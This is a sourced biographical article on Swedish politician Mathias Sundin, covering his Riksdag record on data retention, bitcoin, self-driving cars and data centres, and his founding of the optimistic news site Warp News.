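# Mathias Sundin, Swedish politician and founder of Warp News

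## From local politics in Norrköping to a seat in parliament

Mathias Sundin (born 1978) is a Swedish politician and publisher who sat in the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, for the Liberals from 2014 to 2018. He then co-founded the Warp Institute and its optimistic news site, Warp News, and in 2023 and 2024 he served on the AI Commission, a committee that the Swedish government appointed to propose AI policy. He first drew attention outside Sweden in the summer of 2014, when he was running for parliament and took campaign donations only in bitcoin.

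### Lists, marks and substitutes

Swedes elect the 349 members of the Riksdag by voting for parties. Each party has a ranked list of candidates in each of 29 constituencies, and the seats it wins there normally go to the names at the top. To win any seats, a party needs 4 percent of the national vote or 12 percent in a single constituency.

A voter can also mark one candidate's name on the ballot. These personal votes move a candidate above the party's own ranking only if they equal at least 5 percent of the party's votes in the constituency. The 2014 parliamentary election was the first with this threshold, which had previously been 8 percent. If a party wins only one seat in a county, the seat goes to the candidate who ranks first after officials count the personal votes.

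Sundin belonged to the Liberals, a centre-right party that won 24 seats in 2010 and 19 in 2014. The party was called Folkpartiet, the Liberal People's Party, until November 2015. It governed with the Moderates, the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats from 2006 to 2014, so a Liberal who voted against a government bill in those years was voting against a cabinet that included Liberal ministers.

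When a member takes leave for a month or more, a candidate from the same party substitutes, with a full vote in the chamber. Fifteen committees of 17 members each do most of the detailed work, and deputy members fill in for absent colleagues. A committee examines every bill and recommends a decision before the chamber votes, and members who disagree attach a written reservation. The main tools for members outside the government are motions, which are written proposals that the Riksdag votes on and usually rejects, and interpellations, which are formal questions that a minister must answer in a debate in the chamber.

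### Norrköping and American politics

Sundin trained as a teacher and rose through local politics in Norrköping, an old industrial city in Östergötland. By July 2014, aged 36, he was the city's deputy mayor, according to The Local, an English-language news site about Sweden. The title is a loose translation, since Swedish cities do not elect mayors and the English term usually refers to leading members of the municipal government.

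He also blogged and commented in the media on American politics, and he wrote a political thriller. He supported the Republicans, which was unusual for a Swede, and worked on John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. In 2012 he told The Local that supporting the party openly made for a "strange existence" in Sweden, where people asked him odd questions and he constantly had to explain himself.

In 2010, an election year, he knocked on 10,001 doors by his own count. He did not win a seat that autumn, but he finished high enough among the party's candidates in Östergötland to be next in line when its sitting member took leave. In the minutes of the Riksdag (2012) for 15 March, the Speaker announces that Karin Granbom Ellison will be away from 1 May to 31 December and that Sundin will serve in her place.

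### The 2012 vote on stored data

Data retention was already an issue when he entered parliament. A 2006 EU directive required member states to make phone and internet companies store traffic data, which showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The police could then request the records when investigating serious crime.

Sweden was slow to comply with the Data Retention Directive. According to the trade association TechSverige's *Traffic data retention decided in Parliament* (2012), a fierce privacy debate around the 2009 European elections led the parties in favour to hold the bill back until after the 2010 election. When it came up in March 2011, opponents used a constitutional rule that allows more than one sixth of those voting to delay for a year a bill that touches on rights and freedoms. TechSverige's *IT&Telecom companies comment on Parliament's decision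 on the Data Retention Directive* (2011) reports that 62 members voted for delay and 281 for immediate adoption, with 6 absent. Delay required 58 of the 343 votes cast.

The Riksdag adopted the law on 21 March 2012, after the delay ended. The vote was 233 to 41, according to *In Grand Deceivefest, Swedish Parliament Just Voted For Data Retention* (2012), an angry post on the site of Rick Falkvinge, founder of Sweden's Pirate Party. The Swedish law went further than the directive in two ways, one of which was storing a mobile phone's position at the end of a call.

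Sundin says he had promised voters he would oppose the data retention directive, entered the Riksdag in May and voted against his party. That vote cannot have been on the retention law itself, because the Riksdag adopted it six weeks before he took his seat. The law came into force on 1 May 2012, the day his service began.

The most likely candidate is a companion bill on how the police could access such data. The Riksdag's Justice Committee finished its report, *De brottsbekämpande myndigheternas tillgång till uppgifter om elektronisk kommunikation* ("Law enforcement authorities' access to data on electronic communications"), on 26 April, and the chamber debated it on 10 May, according to that day's minutes (Riksdag, 2012). The timing fits, and so does the subject, because the last of the report's twelve points amended the new retention law's rules on handling the stored data. This is still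 an inference, and Sundin is the only source for how he voted.

If he did vote no on this bill, he broke with his party. Members of four opposition parties attached ten reservations to the report, but no Liberal did, and the Liberal on the committee, Johan Pehrson, took part in the decision without dissent. Judging by two votes on other matters in the same fortnight, Liberals rarely broke ranks. All 21 Liberals present sided with the committee on disability policy, according to the minutes of the Riksdag (2012) for 3 May, and all 22 present did so on energy policy a week later.

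A no to this bill is harder to interpret than a no to data retention, because the bill cut both ways on privacy. It closed a route by which investigators had obtained data straight from the operators without going to court. From then on they would need a court's permission in a criminal investigation, or a prosecutor's provisional one in urgent cases. The Constitution Committee welcomed this as a gain for privacy. But the bill also

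- allowed secret monitoring in an investigation that did not yet have a suspect,
- let the police and customs decide for themselves when they gathered data for intelligence purposes, with an oversight board checking afterwards,
- gave the authorities access to the location of phones that were switched on but not in use, and to lists of all the phones that had been in a given area.

Someone who had promised to fight data retention had reasons to reject that second half, whatever the merits of the first.

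In his next recorded step, Sundin stayed with his party on a technical matter, though it concerned the safeguards for the data whose storage he had promised to oppose. In March the Riksdag had required the government to submit its regulations on protecting the stored data for approval. Less than three months later the four governing parties proposed abolishing that requirement. The Constitution Committee's opinion, printed in the Riksdag's *Skyddsåtgärder för trafikuppgifter lagrade för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2012) ("Protective measures for traffic data stored for law enforcement purposes"), supported them on the ground that later changes would hardly need such scrutiny. The committee's chair, the Green Peter Eriksson, and a Left Party member dissented, but Sundin, sitting in as a deputy, did not.

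The firmest evidence of his position is a motion he submitted alone on 26 September. Sundin (2012), in *Datalagringsdirektivet* ("The Data Retention Directive"), asked the Riksdag to abolish the Swedish legislation based on the directive and to have Sweden work for the directive's repeal in the EU. He objected to the breadth of the storage, which covered every call, text message and use of the internet, with time and position. The motion put him on record against a law that his own party had helped to pass, whatever happened in the chamber in May.

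In October, out of the same concern, he and his party colleague Gunnar Andrén proposed that drivers be allowed to pay congestion charges in cash. In a second motion, they asked the government for proposals on personal privacy. The Riksdag rejected both motions, according to *Mathias Sundin (Lib)*, its official page on his assignments and proposals. His time as a substitute ended on 31 December 2012.

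The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive, which Sundin had opposed, on 8 April 2014. The Riksdag record shows that he cited the ruling in an interpellation that November.

### A campaign in bitcoin

Sundin was by then back in politics at the national level, with a stunt that had a serious purpose. On 10 July 2014, two months before the general election of 14 September, he announced that his campaign would accept donations only in bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009 that people can send each other without a bank.

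Sundin had several reasons for accepting only bitcoin, and raising money was not the main one. In *This politician only accepts Bitcoin—and it's working*, a report for the Daily Dot, Aaron Sankin quotes an email in which Sundin calls bitcoin a symbol of a world becoming connected in a new way. Sundin wanted to spread its use and show politicians and regulators that they need not fear it. He also hoped that a well-funded campaign would lead candidates in other countries to copy him. At first, he wrote, he had seen only the negative headlines and thought bitcoin was a speculative bubble. Then he read up on it and discovered that he could pay for pizza with it. He later drew a lesson for Warp News from that first impression.

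Sundin told the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk that the platform underneath bitcoin might matter more than the currency. CoinDesk's *Swedish Parliamentary Candidate to Raise Bitcoin-Only Campaign Funds* lists education reform, the tax system and privacy among his priorities, with bitcoin as the biggest. He now sounded milder on privacy than in his 2012 motion, and spoke of balancing it against the fight against terrorism.

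About 30 donations arrived on the first day, but Sundin gave CoinDesk no amounts. Under Swedish law, donors could remain anonymous if each gave less than 4.7 bitcoin, which Sankin put at roughly 20,000 kronor or 3,000 dollars. CoinDesk describes the same figure as the most bitcoin a campaign could accept. Thirty gifts below 4.7 bitcoin each could have totalled anywhere from very little to nearly 600,000 kronor.

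The scheme's weak point was anonymity. Sankin remarked that effectively anonymous donations are not much of a sign of a transparent political system. The problem is worse when the candidate promises to defend the donors' favourite technology against regulation. The law kept each anonymous gift small, but voters still could not tell how much of the total came from people with a stake in bitcoin.

Sundin called himself the world's first bitcoin-only political candidate. He may have been, but only narrowly, since a candidate for the US Congress declared a bitcoin-only campaign within days of his announcement. Two Texan politicians, Steve Stockman and Greg Abbott, had already accepted bitcoin alongside ordinary money. The novelty earned Sundin coverage in CoinDesk, the Daily Dot and The Local, which publish in English and probably had few readers who could vote in Östergötland.

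His main promise to bitcoin's supporters was to resist what he called "knee-jerk regulation" of bitcoin and other disruptive technologies. In 2014 such regulation was only a possibility in Sweden. The central bank had warned in 2013 that virtual currencies were no alternative to national ones, but a few months later, Sankin notes, it judged their effect on the Swedish economy "essentially positive". A later research paper from the bank found little bitcoin trading in the country and no measurable effect on retail payments or financial stability. Sundin said that few Swedish lawmakers had given bitcoin any thought. That made his promise easy to make, but it also meant that a member who knew the subject might have some influence if a proposal came.

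### Did bitcoin win him the seat?

Sundin won a seat in parliament after accepting only bitcoin for new donations in the last two months of his campaign. CoinDesk's *Swedish Politician Elected to Parliament on Bitcoin-Only Donations* described the campaign as funded solely in bitcoin. But in the site's own July report, Sundin had said that the weight of his party and his existing financing would carry him through, however the fundraising went.

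After the election, Sundin told CoinDesk that bitcoin had helped to get him noticed, but he doubted it had won him the seat, which he credited to his more general policies. This is believable, since he had every reason to claim the opposite. His local campaign had been cheap, so extra money can have made only a limited difference, and the donations came from all over the world, mostly from people who could not vote for him.

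Whether the Liberals won a seat in Östergötland depended on the party's total vote there. A candidate's own campaign could add to that total and attract personal votes, which decide which Liberal gets the seat. Even a large personal vote would not show that bitcoin was the cause, since voters also knew Sundin as deputy mayor and a former member of the Riksdag, and some had perhaps met him on their doorstep.

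During the campaign, he made a public commitment on technology policy before an international audience. He took his seat on 29 September 2014, and eight days later he joined the Constitution Committee, this time as a full member.

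## What he did in the Riksdag, 2014 to 2018

The Liberals were in opposition when Sundin came back to the Riksdag. A minority government of Social Democrats and Greens took office in October 2014. With the Left Party it could usually count on 159 of the 349 seats, against 141 for the four centre-right parties. The Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party that the others avoided working with, held the remaining 49. Sundin could get something done if he persuaded a minister, or if the centre-right and the Sweden Democrats voted the same way.

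The Riksdag lists these committee posts for him:

| Committee | Role | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Full member | 7 October 2014 – 9 June 2016 |
| Taxation | Deputy member | 7 October 2014 – 9 June 2016 |
| Taxation | Full member | 9 June 2016 – 24 September 2018 |
| Justice | Deputy member | 5 November 2014 – 27 September 2016 |
| Industry and Trade | Deputy member | 5 November 2014 – 24 September 2018 |
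| Foreign Affairs | Deputy member | 5 November 2014 – 24 September 2018 |
| Finance | Deputy member | 9 June 2016 – 24 September 2018 |
| Transport and Communications | Deputy member | 29 September 2016 – 24 September 2018 |

He was never a full member of the committees on industry and transport, which handle much of technology policy. He therefore did most of his work on technology through interpellations, written questions and motions.

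### Examining ministers

The Constitution Committee prepares laws on elections, press freedom and the constitution, and it also examines how ministers do their jobs. Any member of the Riksdag can report a minister to it. The committee then requests government documents, may question the minister in a public hearing, and publishes its verdict. It judges whether the minister followed the law and proper procedure, not whether the policy was wise. It cannot dismiss ministers, but it can decide to prosecute them for crimes committed in office. Usually the only penalty is public criticism, which carries more weight when the minister's own party colleagues on the committee agree with it.

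Sundin has said that the committee was unanimous for the first time in its history while he sat on it. The official record supports this only in part. The Riksdag's summary of the 2016 scrutiny report mentions 48 complaints against ministers but not whether the members agreed. The register gives the number of reservations for the committee's other reports that spring, including sixteen for the one on rights and freedoms, but gives no number for the scrutiny report. This is consistent with a unanimous verdict but doesn't show that it was the first, which would require every earlier committee since 1809 to have split. The committee finished the report on 7 June 2016, two days before Sundin moved to the Taxation Committee.

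### Self-driving cars

On 5 November 2015 Sundin filed three interpellations, on self-driving cars, data centres and attacks on Israeli civilians. On 11 December he had a friendly debate about the one on cars with the infrastructure minister, the Social Democrat Anna Johansson (Riksdag, 2015).

Sundin asked whether she would change the law to keep up with self-driving cars. His main argument was safety. Just under 300 people a year died on Swedish roads and more than a million worldwide, he said, while Google's test cars had driven about 2 million kilometres in six years without causing an accident. Two months later, one of them hit a bus in California, and Google accepted part of the blame. He thought most of the legal changes could wait a few years, but that liability had to be settled sooner. Swedish practice presumed a human driver whom a prosecutor could charge after a crash, and he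 found it unreasonable to charge someone who had only pressed a button. Volvo's Drive Me project was due to give 100 self-driving cars to ordinary customers in Gothenburg in 2017.

Johansson replied that the government had just appointed an inquiry, which would report on trials by 1 April 2016 and on everything else, including liability, privacy and data security, in November 2017. She was more cautious than Sundin about the benefits. She said self-driving cars might lead people to travel more by car, and the large gains in road capacity would come only when practically all cars drove themselves. She also said an expensive new technology would not soon help poorer countries, where many of the injured had been in accidents involving mopeds. She did not answer Sundin's question about whether other EU countries were resisting.

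According to the car industry association BIL Sweden, the government appointed the inquiry on 12 November 2015, a week after Sundin filed his interpellation. He probably did not cause it, because a government normally needs more than a week to draft an inquiry's terms. At least four other members had raised the issue that year, although he has said that no politicians were working on it. Erik Ottoson, a Moderate, had asked Johansson much the same question in the summer, in the Riksdag's *Autonoma fordon på svenska vägar* ("Autonomous vehicles on Swedish roads"). On 2 October the Centre Party's Nordin (2015) asked for a review of the law in *Självkörande bilars ansvar* ("The liability of self-driving cars"). Three days later two more Moderates, Hjälmered and Rosencrantz (2015), asked for the changes needed to allow the cars on the road, in *Självstyrande bilar* ("Self-steering cars").

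Sundin did more than most to keep self-driving cars under discussion. In the spring of 2016 he took part in a seminar on them in the Riksdag with Volvo Cars. *Anna Nilsson-Ehle debating autonomous driving at the Swedish Parliament* (2016), a notice from the vehicle safety research centre SAFER about what was probably the same event, lists Volvo Cars' chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, among the panellists, along with people from two transport authorities and the safety equipment maker Autoliv. Sundin predicted that in 20 years it would be illegal for people to drive themselves in everyday traffic, according to Aftonbladet's *Will not be allowed to drive yourself* (2016). That October, he submitted a motion, *Självkörande bilar i Sverige* ("Self-driving cars in Sweden"), asking the government to propose new legislation quickly. The chamber rejected it.

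The inquiry delivered its first part in 2016, and rules for trials on public roads took effect in July 2017. *Vägen till självkörande fordon* ("The road to self-driving vehicles"), a May 2017 presentation by the head of the inquiry, Bjelfvenstam (2017), still gave 28 November as the deadline for the rest, but the final report did not appear until 2018. Volvo fell further behind. In a question to the government, published by the Riksdag, a Moderate noted that two of the 100 cars had gone into test driving after the launch on 12 December 2017.

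Sundin was right about liability, which Sweden has still not settled. Drive Sweden, a national programme for automated transport, describes a more recent investigation that calls unclear liability the greatest obstacle to bringing self-driving vehicles to market. The government still supports the technology. In the Ministry of Rural Affairs and Infrastructure's *Sveriges ståndpunkt kring FSD och självkörande fordon* (2026) ("Sweden's position on FSD and self-driving vehicles"), the infrastructure minister says Sweden wants to promote it and aims for EU-wide approvals.

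### Server halls and the price of electricity

Sundin took up data centres within months of taking his seat. In a written question to the finance minister in January 2015, listed by the Riksdag, he pointed out that industry paid an electricity tax of 0.5 öre (hundredths of a krona) per kilowatt-hour while data centres paid 19 öre, 38 times as much. His examples were Facebook's data centre in Luleå, in the far north, and KNC Miner's in nearby Boden. KNC Miner used its computers to produce bitcoin, so a tax cut would also have helped the bitcoin industry, whose supporters had donated to his campaign.

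In a broader interpellation that November, he wanted the government to draw up a national strategy for attracting data centres. He debated it with the industry minister, Mikael Damberg, on 20 November, according to the minutes of the Riksdag (2015). Sundin had just visited Facebook's data centre in Luleå, its first outside the United States. He said the cold climate had received most of the attention, but the company also valued the steady supply of carbon-free electricity and the reliable grid. He cited a forecast of 700 new centres of that size worldwide by 2020 and an estimate that Sweden might win 30 to 40 of them, adding that nobody could know. He suggested Norrköping, where his party governed with Damberg's, as a suitable place because it was used to power-intensive industries.

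Damberg agreed about the opportunity but declined to write a strategy. Business Sweden, the national agency for promoting exports and investment, already had the task of attracting data centres, and he did not want to wait for new strategy documents. He said Norrköping could call Business Sweden if it was interested. Sundin also complained that Damberg had promised a start-up policy but had not yet hired the official who was to work on it. Damberg replied that the previous government, which included the Liberals, had gone eight years without one.

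Sundin got what he wanted on the tax. A month before the debate, a government inquiry had proposed the industrial rate of 0.5 öre for larger data centres, as Uppsala municipality noted in its comments on the proposal. The lower rate took effect in January 2017. Sundin had asked for it early, but the Sweden Democrats had made the same demand in the motion *Serverhallar* ("Server halls") by Bäckström Johansson (2015), and the government acted on its inquiry. The strategy did not come while Sundin was in the Riksdag, and Bäckström Johansson was still asking for one in a new motion for the 2018–19 session. In 2023 a government that included the Liberals abolished the tax break.

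### Hyperloop and a Swede on Mars

Some of his other ideas were harder for a minister to act on. In 2016 he submitted a written question, an interpellation and a motion on building a hyperloop, a proposed system that would send passenger capsules through near-airless tubes at very high speed. No commercial line exists. In the motion he asked only for a study, but the Riksdag rejected it.

Space policy suited him better, because Sweden has launched research rockets from Esrange, near Kiruna, since the 1960s. In June 2016 he asked the government about space tourism and argued that Sweden was well placed to host one of Europe's spaceports. He and Christer Fuglesang, then the only Swede who had been in space, also put forward proposals for a Swedish space policy. In his 2017–18 motion *En svensk till Mars och andra förslag till en svensk rymdstrategi* ("A Swede to Mars and other proposals for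 a Swedish space strategy"), Sundin asked the government to include his goals in the strategy it was preparing.

His party adopted at least some of these ideas. When the government presented its space strategy in 2018, the Liberals responded with a motion that repeats sentences from his earlier one almost word for word. Both say that Sweden had missed the start of a new space race but was just behind the leaders thanks to decades of experience. The party wanted concrete goals and private crewed flights from Swedish soil, and it thought politicians' main job was to remove obstacles. Sundin and his party colleague Örnebjär also submitted their own motion, *med anledning av skr. 2017/18:259 En strategi för svensk rymdverksamhet* ("in response to the government's strategy for Swedish space activities"), which called Mars humanity's next great discovery and said that Sweden should take an active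 part in it.

He also took up more ordinary obstacles for technology companies. He asked ministers about the EU's payment directive, which mattered to Stockholm's financial start-ups, about flexible contracts for public IT projects, and about letting foreign programmers keep their work permits when they changed jobs. In the 2016 motion *Framtidens digitala lösningar* ("The digital solutions of the future"), he called for a review of the laws that stood in the way of fully digital public administration, and for a joint effort to open up public data.

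### Israel and an alliance of democracies

Sundin's main foreign policy subject was Israel. The government recognised Palestine on 30 October 2014, the day after a gunman shot a rabbi in Jerusalem. A week later Sundin filed an interpellation about moderate forces in the new state. In March 2015 he questioned a 500 million kronor increase in Swedish aid to the Palestinian Authority, to 1.5 billion kronor, after the Palestinians had condemned Sweden.

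On 5 November 2015, Sundin filed an interpellation on the condemnation of attacks on Israeli civilians. The text in the Riksdag's register begins with a count for the preceding month: 57 attacks with knives or other blades, five shootings and six car rammings. The foreign minister, Margot Wallström, was ill on the day she was due to answer it and three other interpellations. When the subject came up in early December, she said that Israel's response must not take the form of extrajudicial executions. The Israeli government protested, and the Liberals' leader, Jan Björklund, filed an interpellation about the remark. A week after the debate, Wallström told the chamber that it was unfortunate when people reacted strongly on false grounds, and that Sweden was a friend of Israel. Sundin was one of several members who had pressed her on the attacks, so he had some part in provoking the exchange,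 which was one of the most publicised of the term but did not change Swedish policy towards Israel.

He also argued for an alliance of democracies. John McCain, for whom Sundin had once campaigned, had proposed a similar "League of Democracies" in 2008. Sweden did not take up the idea.

### What the chamber approved

Sundin's most ambitious motion was on the constitution and democracy. On 6 October 2015 he and party colleagues made seven demands, beginning with a constitutional court, which Sweden does not have. Any Swedish court can refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the constitution, but only in the case before it. A constitutional court can usually strike the law down for everyone. The Riksdag rejected six of the demands and approved one.

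One approval in seven was a good result for the opposition. Twelve motions that Sundin headed between 2014 and 2017 contained 26 demands, and this was the only one to pass. The Riksdag also rejected all 57 demands in a housing motion that party leader Björklund headed in October 2017 and Sundin also signed. Even when the Riksdag approves a demand, it normally only asks the government to act, and the government can take years or decline.

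Most of his successes were joint ones. In 2015 he and members of the other centre-right parties signed a motion for, among other things, an inquiry into letting people claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights. The Riksdag backed such an inquiry in April 2016, while he was still on the Constitution Committee, and a law followed in 2022. The Riksdag also approved two of thirteen joint tax motions from October and November 2016, including one on exempting more companies from compulsory audits.

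Sundin's campaign against dance permits also worked in the end. Anyone who wanted to hold a public dance in Sweden needed permission from the police, and a bar owner could get into trouble if guests started dancing without it. Sundin signed a motion headed by his party colleague Roger Haddad to abolish the requirement. The Riksdag approved the motion in 2016, but the requirement lasted until July 2023.

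A few of Sundin's rejected proposals later took effect in other ways. In 2014, for example, he proposed that public bodies assess the effects on privacy before deciding on new systems, and EU data protection law has required such assessments for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018. Sweden has not adopted year-round summer time, which he proposed with Robert Hannah in 2016.

He had little success with local causes. He asked the government about a bypass for Söderköping, where summer traffic on the main road had become unsustainable. He also filed a motion for the state to take more responsibility for the abbey museum in Vadstena, and two to make Norrköping's school museum a national museum, alone in 2015 and with members of four other parties in 2016. The chamber rejected all three museum motions.

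### The tax dispute of 2017

Sundin stood in for a time as his party's spokesperson on economic policy, and in that role he took part in the sharpest tax dispute of the term. In 2017 the government planned a new tax on air travel, higher taxes on owners of small companies who pay themselves in dividends, and a slower rise in the income threshold for state income tax, which would have made more people pay it.

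Most members of the Riksdag opposed these plans but had no easy way to stop them. The Riksdag votes on the budget as a package, and because each centre-right party presented its own, the government's would pass with the most votes, even without a majority. So the four centre-right parties threatened a vote of no confidence in the finance minister, Magdalena Andersson. A minister loses office if 175 members vote against them, and the centre-right and the Sweden Democrats together had 190 votes, enough to remove her.

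The government dropped the changes for company owners and the income threshold before it presented its budget that September. It kept the air travel tax, which took effect in April 2018, and the Riksdag held no vote of no confidence in Andersson. The withdrawal of those proposals was a larger and quicker result than any of Sundin's motions had brought, though he shared it with four parties and it depended on the votes of a fifth. A government that included the Liberals abolished the air travel tax in July 2025. Sundin had left the Riksdag in 2018, after choosing not to stand again.

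## How the Warp Institute and Warp News work, and how they have fared

Sundin, who calls himself the "angry optimist", says he left politics because of a frustration that began with the bitcoin campaign. He had wanted an intelligent discussion about cryptocurrencies, he told The Strategy Story, a business site that interviews founders, but people only wanted to talk about the problems. The same thing happened "over and over again" as he worked on other technology issues in parliament. The founders he met were optimists, and people dismissed them in public debate. He concluded that optimists create the future, and when his term ended in 2018 he set out to create more optimists.

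His debates in the Riksdag were less gloomy than this suggests. The ministers he questioned about data centres and self-driving cars were open to both, and a minister about to change the law has to ask about problems.

### Do optimists create the future?

The reasoning behind Warp has three steps:

1. Most news is negative, and it makes people pessimistic about the future.
2. Optimists have more ideas than pessimists and do more with them.
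3. Accurate but optimistic news will therefore create more optimists, and progress will come faster.

Sundin told The Strategy Story that with faster progress, humanity could save millions of lives a year, solve climate change and have an abundance of healthy food and cheap, clean energy.

The claim that optimists achieve more rests partly on the founders Sundin met, who are a skewed sample. A member of parliament mostly meets founders whose companies have survived. Others were just as hopeful and went bankrupt. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed almost 3,000 new business owners in the United States. About 80 percent put their chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third were certain they would succeed. Poorly prepared owners were as confident as the rest.

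Optimism may even hurt a founder's company. *Entrepreneurs' Optimism and New Venture Performance* (Hmieleski and Baron, 2009) found that revenue and employment grew more slowly in new firms with more optimistic founders. But founders are already optimistic as a group, so this is stronger evidence that founders can be too optimistic than that pessimists would do better.

A weaker version of Sundin's conclusion is compatible with these findings. Hardly anyone starts a company without believing it can work, and if a few successes are large enough, society may gain from optimists even if most of them fail. But this argument depends on people's confidence in their own projects, whereas Warp publishes news about the state of the world. People commonly expect their own lives to go well while expecting their country to decline, so learning that child mortality has fallen does not necessarily make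 someone more willing to start a company.

He also said that pessimists don't push the human race forward. The history of the ozone layer is a counterexample. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut their production. Sundin could answer that the two chemists were optimists because they thought a warning would help, but that would make everyone who works on a problem an optimist and his claim true by definition.

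### What "fact-based" adds

Warp calls its outlook fact-based optimism, the view that data on past progress make it rational to expect a better future. For example, the share of children worldwide who died before the age of five fell from about 9 percent in 1990 to below 4 percent by the early 2020s. Many people are unaware of such progress. For *Factfulness* (2018), the Swedish physician Hans Rosling and his co-authors asked people in 14 countries how the share of humanity in extreme poverty had changed over the previous 20 years. It had almost halved, but only 7 percent chose that answer from three options, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing.

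Sundin claimed more than the data support when he told The Strategy Story that most of the world's problems are getting smaller "and we know how to solve all of them". Many problems have shrunk, but the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises every year, and the number of people displaced by war and persecution roughly doubled between 2014 and 2024. Nobody knew how to cure Alzheimer's disease when he said this. Past progress is also weak evidence about unprecedented dangers, which is a problem for Warp's articles on AI risk.

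### From a Facebook group to a news site

Warp began as a Facebook group. The Warp Institute, a nonprofit foundation, followed, and then Warp News, which Sundin says launched in late 2020. The Institute was active by January of that year, when the podcast The Menswear Shift (2020) introduced Magnus Aschan as the Institute's chief operating officer. The podcast described the Institute as a community of "fact-based optimists" that wanted to find and help fund the best ideas for speeding up innovation.

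Aschan brought the experience in journalism, as a former editor-in-chief of *TechWorld* and *Computer Sweden*, two Swedish IT publications. He also had a company, Teknikministeriet ("the Ministry of Technology"), that helped brands with content about technology.

Sundin is sometimes called Warp's founder and sometimes a co-founder. "Co-founder" is correct for Warp News, since The Strategy Story names four people who started it (Sundin, Aschan, Rich Spuller and Eric Porper). By Sundin's account, the Institute grew out of his own frustration, so "founder" fairly describes his part in the idea, though he did not run it alone.

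### Readers, supporters and friendly companies

Warp News covers technology, science and human progress. It publishes a weekly newsletter, and people can read it free or pay to become "Premium Supporters". In the interview with The Strategy Story, which probably dates from 2021, Sundin said that Warp found most of its readers and subscribers through Facebook, in both rich and developing countries. It bought advertisements there and ran a large group where members discussed only the positive aspects of a news item and possible solutions.

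He put the community at 40,000 people. That figure is the company's own and does not separate paying supporters from people who had only joined a group or signed up for a free newsletter. The interview also quotes two satisfied readers. One was an 18-year-old Ugandan who hoped to change lives through technology, and the other said the newsletter helped his children "to believe a little more in humanity".

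Sundin called this community Warp's strongest asset. Volunteers and paying supporters helped write the *Warp News Manifesto*, and a couple of the supporters contributed ideas that became central to it. Sundin credited the wisdom of crowds, which he called the strongest force on Earth. The term usually refers to the finding that the average of many people's guesses can be more accurate than an expert's, because their errors cancel out. This works best when people err in different directions. People who come together because they are optimists will tend to err in the same direction, and a rule against discussing problems makes it harder for them to correct each other.

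Covering companies raises the same difficulty, because a publication that gets access by being optimistic has a reason to play down bad news. Sundin said Warp's focus could get it "unique access" to entrepreneurs, such as those at Heart Aerospace, a Swedish maker of electric aircraft that Warp was going to follow. He expected readers to get ideas from such coverage and start companies, which Warp could also cover. At the time, Heart was planning a 19-seat electric plane for 2026. In 2022 it replaced that design with a 30-seat hybrid and moved the date to 2028. Readers who wanted to know whether electric flight was coming needed to hear about the delay as much as about the launch.

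### Is the news too negative?

In the podcast episode *News media is too negative*, Warp News cites a survey in which 60 percent of Swedes said the news in Swedish media was predominantly negative, 28 percent found it balanced, and 5 percent found it mostly positive. The survey measured people's impressions rather than what the media had published. Mostly negative news is also not necessarily too negative, since a newspaper that reports on a war or a recession has good reason to print bad news.

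Readers' clicks provide stronger evidence. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the American site Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same story. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the share of readers who clicked by 2.3 percent. Upworthy was known for uplifting stories, yet its readers still clicked more often on negative headlines. An editor paid by the click therefore has a reason to make the news sound worse than it is.

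It is less certain whether negative news makes people pessimistic about the future. In *The psychological impact of negative TV news bulletins* (1997), Johnston and Davey showed people bulletins edited to be positive, neutral or negative. Those who saw the negative one became sadder and more anxious, and they worried more about their own problems, including problems unrelated to the news. This is good evidence that negative news affects mood just after a broadcast. It does not establish that years of such news change what people expect of the future, or that weekly good news would reverse that change.

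The main argument against Warp's method is that picking the best events of the week can mislead readers in the same way as picking the worst, the mistake Warp criticizes, even if every article is accurate. Bad news is also useful, and Sundin's own work on the Constitution Committee depended on people who look for faults.

Warp replies that people should read it alongside other media, as a counterweight. That is reasonable for readers who already follow the ordinary news, as most subscribers probably do. It fits less well with Sundin's statement to The Strategy Story that Warp shows people "the world as it really is". A counterweight is one-sided by design, so Warp can claim to improve a reader's picture of the world but not to provide all of it.

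Reporters can also cover progress without leaving out the problems. The Solutions Journalism Network, an American organisation founded in 2013, trains reporters to cover responses to social problems and asks them to include evidence of whether a response works and what its limitations are. A story about an electric plane would then include the battery's range and the missed deadlines, and a reader who wanted to build something would learn more from it.

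### A movement for the young

Warp's most ambitious plan is to build a youth movement. Warp News' *Warp Youth Movement* sets the goal of making it the world's largest youth movement for optimism and reaching millions. A planned Warp Academy would teach the history of human progress, how to spread optimistic news in video, audio and images, and how to lead a movement. The listed teachers include Babak Parviz, an Amazon vice president who helped invent Google Glass; Ulrika Lindstrand, who chaired the Swedish Association of Graduate Engineers; and the Swedish internet pioneer Jonas Birgersson.

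Warp justifies the plan by saying that over half of young people think humanity is doomed, 75 percent find the future frightening, and 40 percent hesitate to have children. The numbers match those in *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman et al., 2021), which surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about what climate change made them think and feel. Warp leaves out the link to climate change and presents the answers as general pessimism about the future. This affects the remedy, because news of progress in medicine or space travel does not address a fear of global warming. Someone with that fear needs to hear about emissions and what governments are doing about them.

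### An AI writer and a narrow escape

In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Warp introduced an AI writer called WALL-Y. Warp has disclosed in notes under the articles that WALL-Y is a bot created in ChatGPT and, later, in Claude. A language model can help a small newsroom by turning a press release or a research paper into a short article in seconds. But language models at the time often made up details, which is a risk for a site that calls itself fact-based. Press releases are also usually optimistic already, so an editor has to check both that the article matches its source and that the source isn't exaggerated.

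Warp had little money to hire people instead. Nordic9's *Warp Institute (private company)*, an entry in a business database, records $360,000 from three investors and describes a free service funded by advertising and paid extras. If the figure is right, the money would have paid a handful of journalists for about a year. The entry lists the Institute as a private company, while Sundin calls it a nonprofit foundation and the parent of Warp News. Investors cannot buy shares in a Swedish foundation, so the money presumably went into a company under the Institute.

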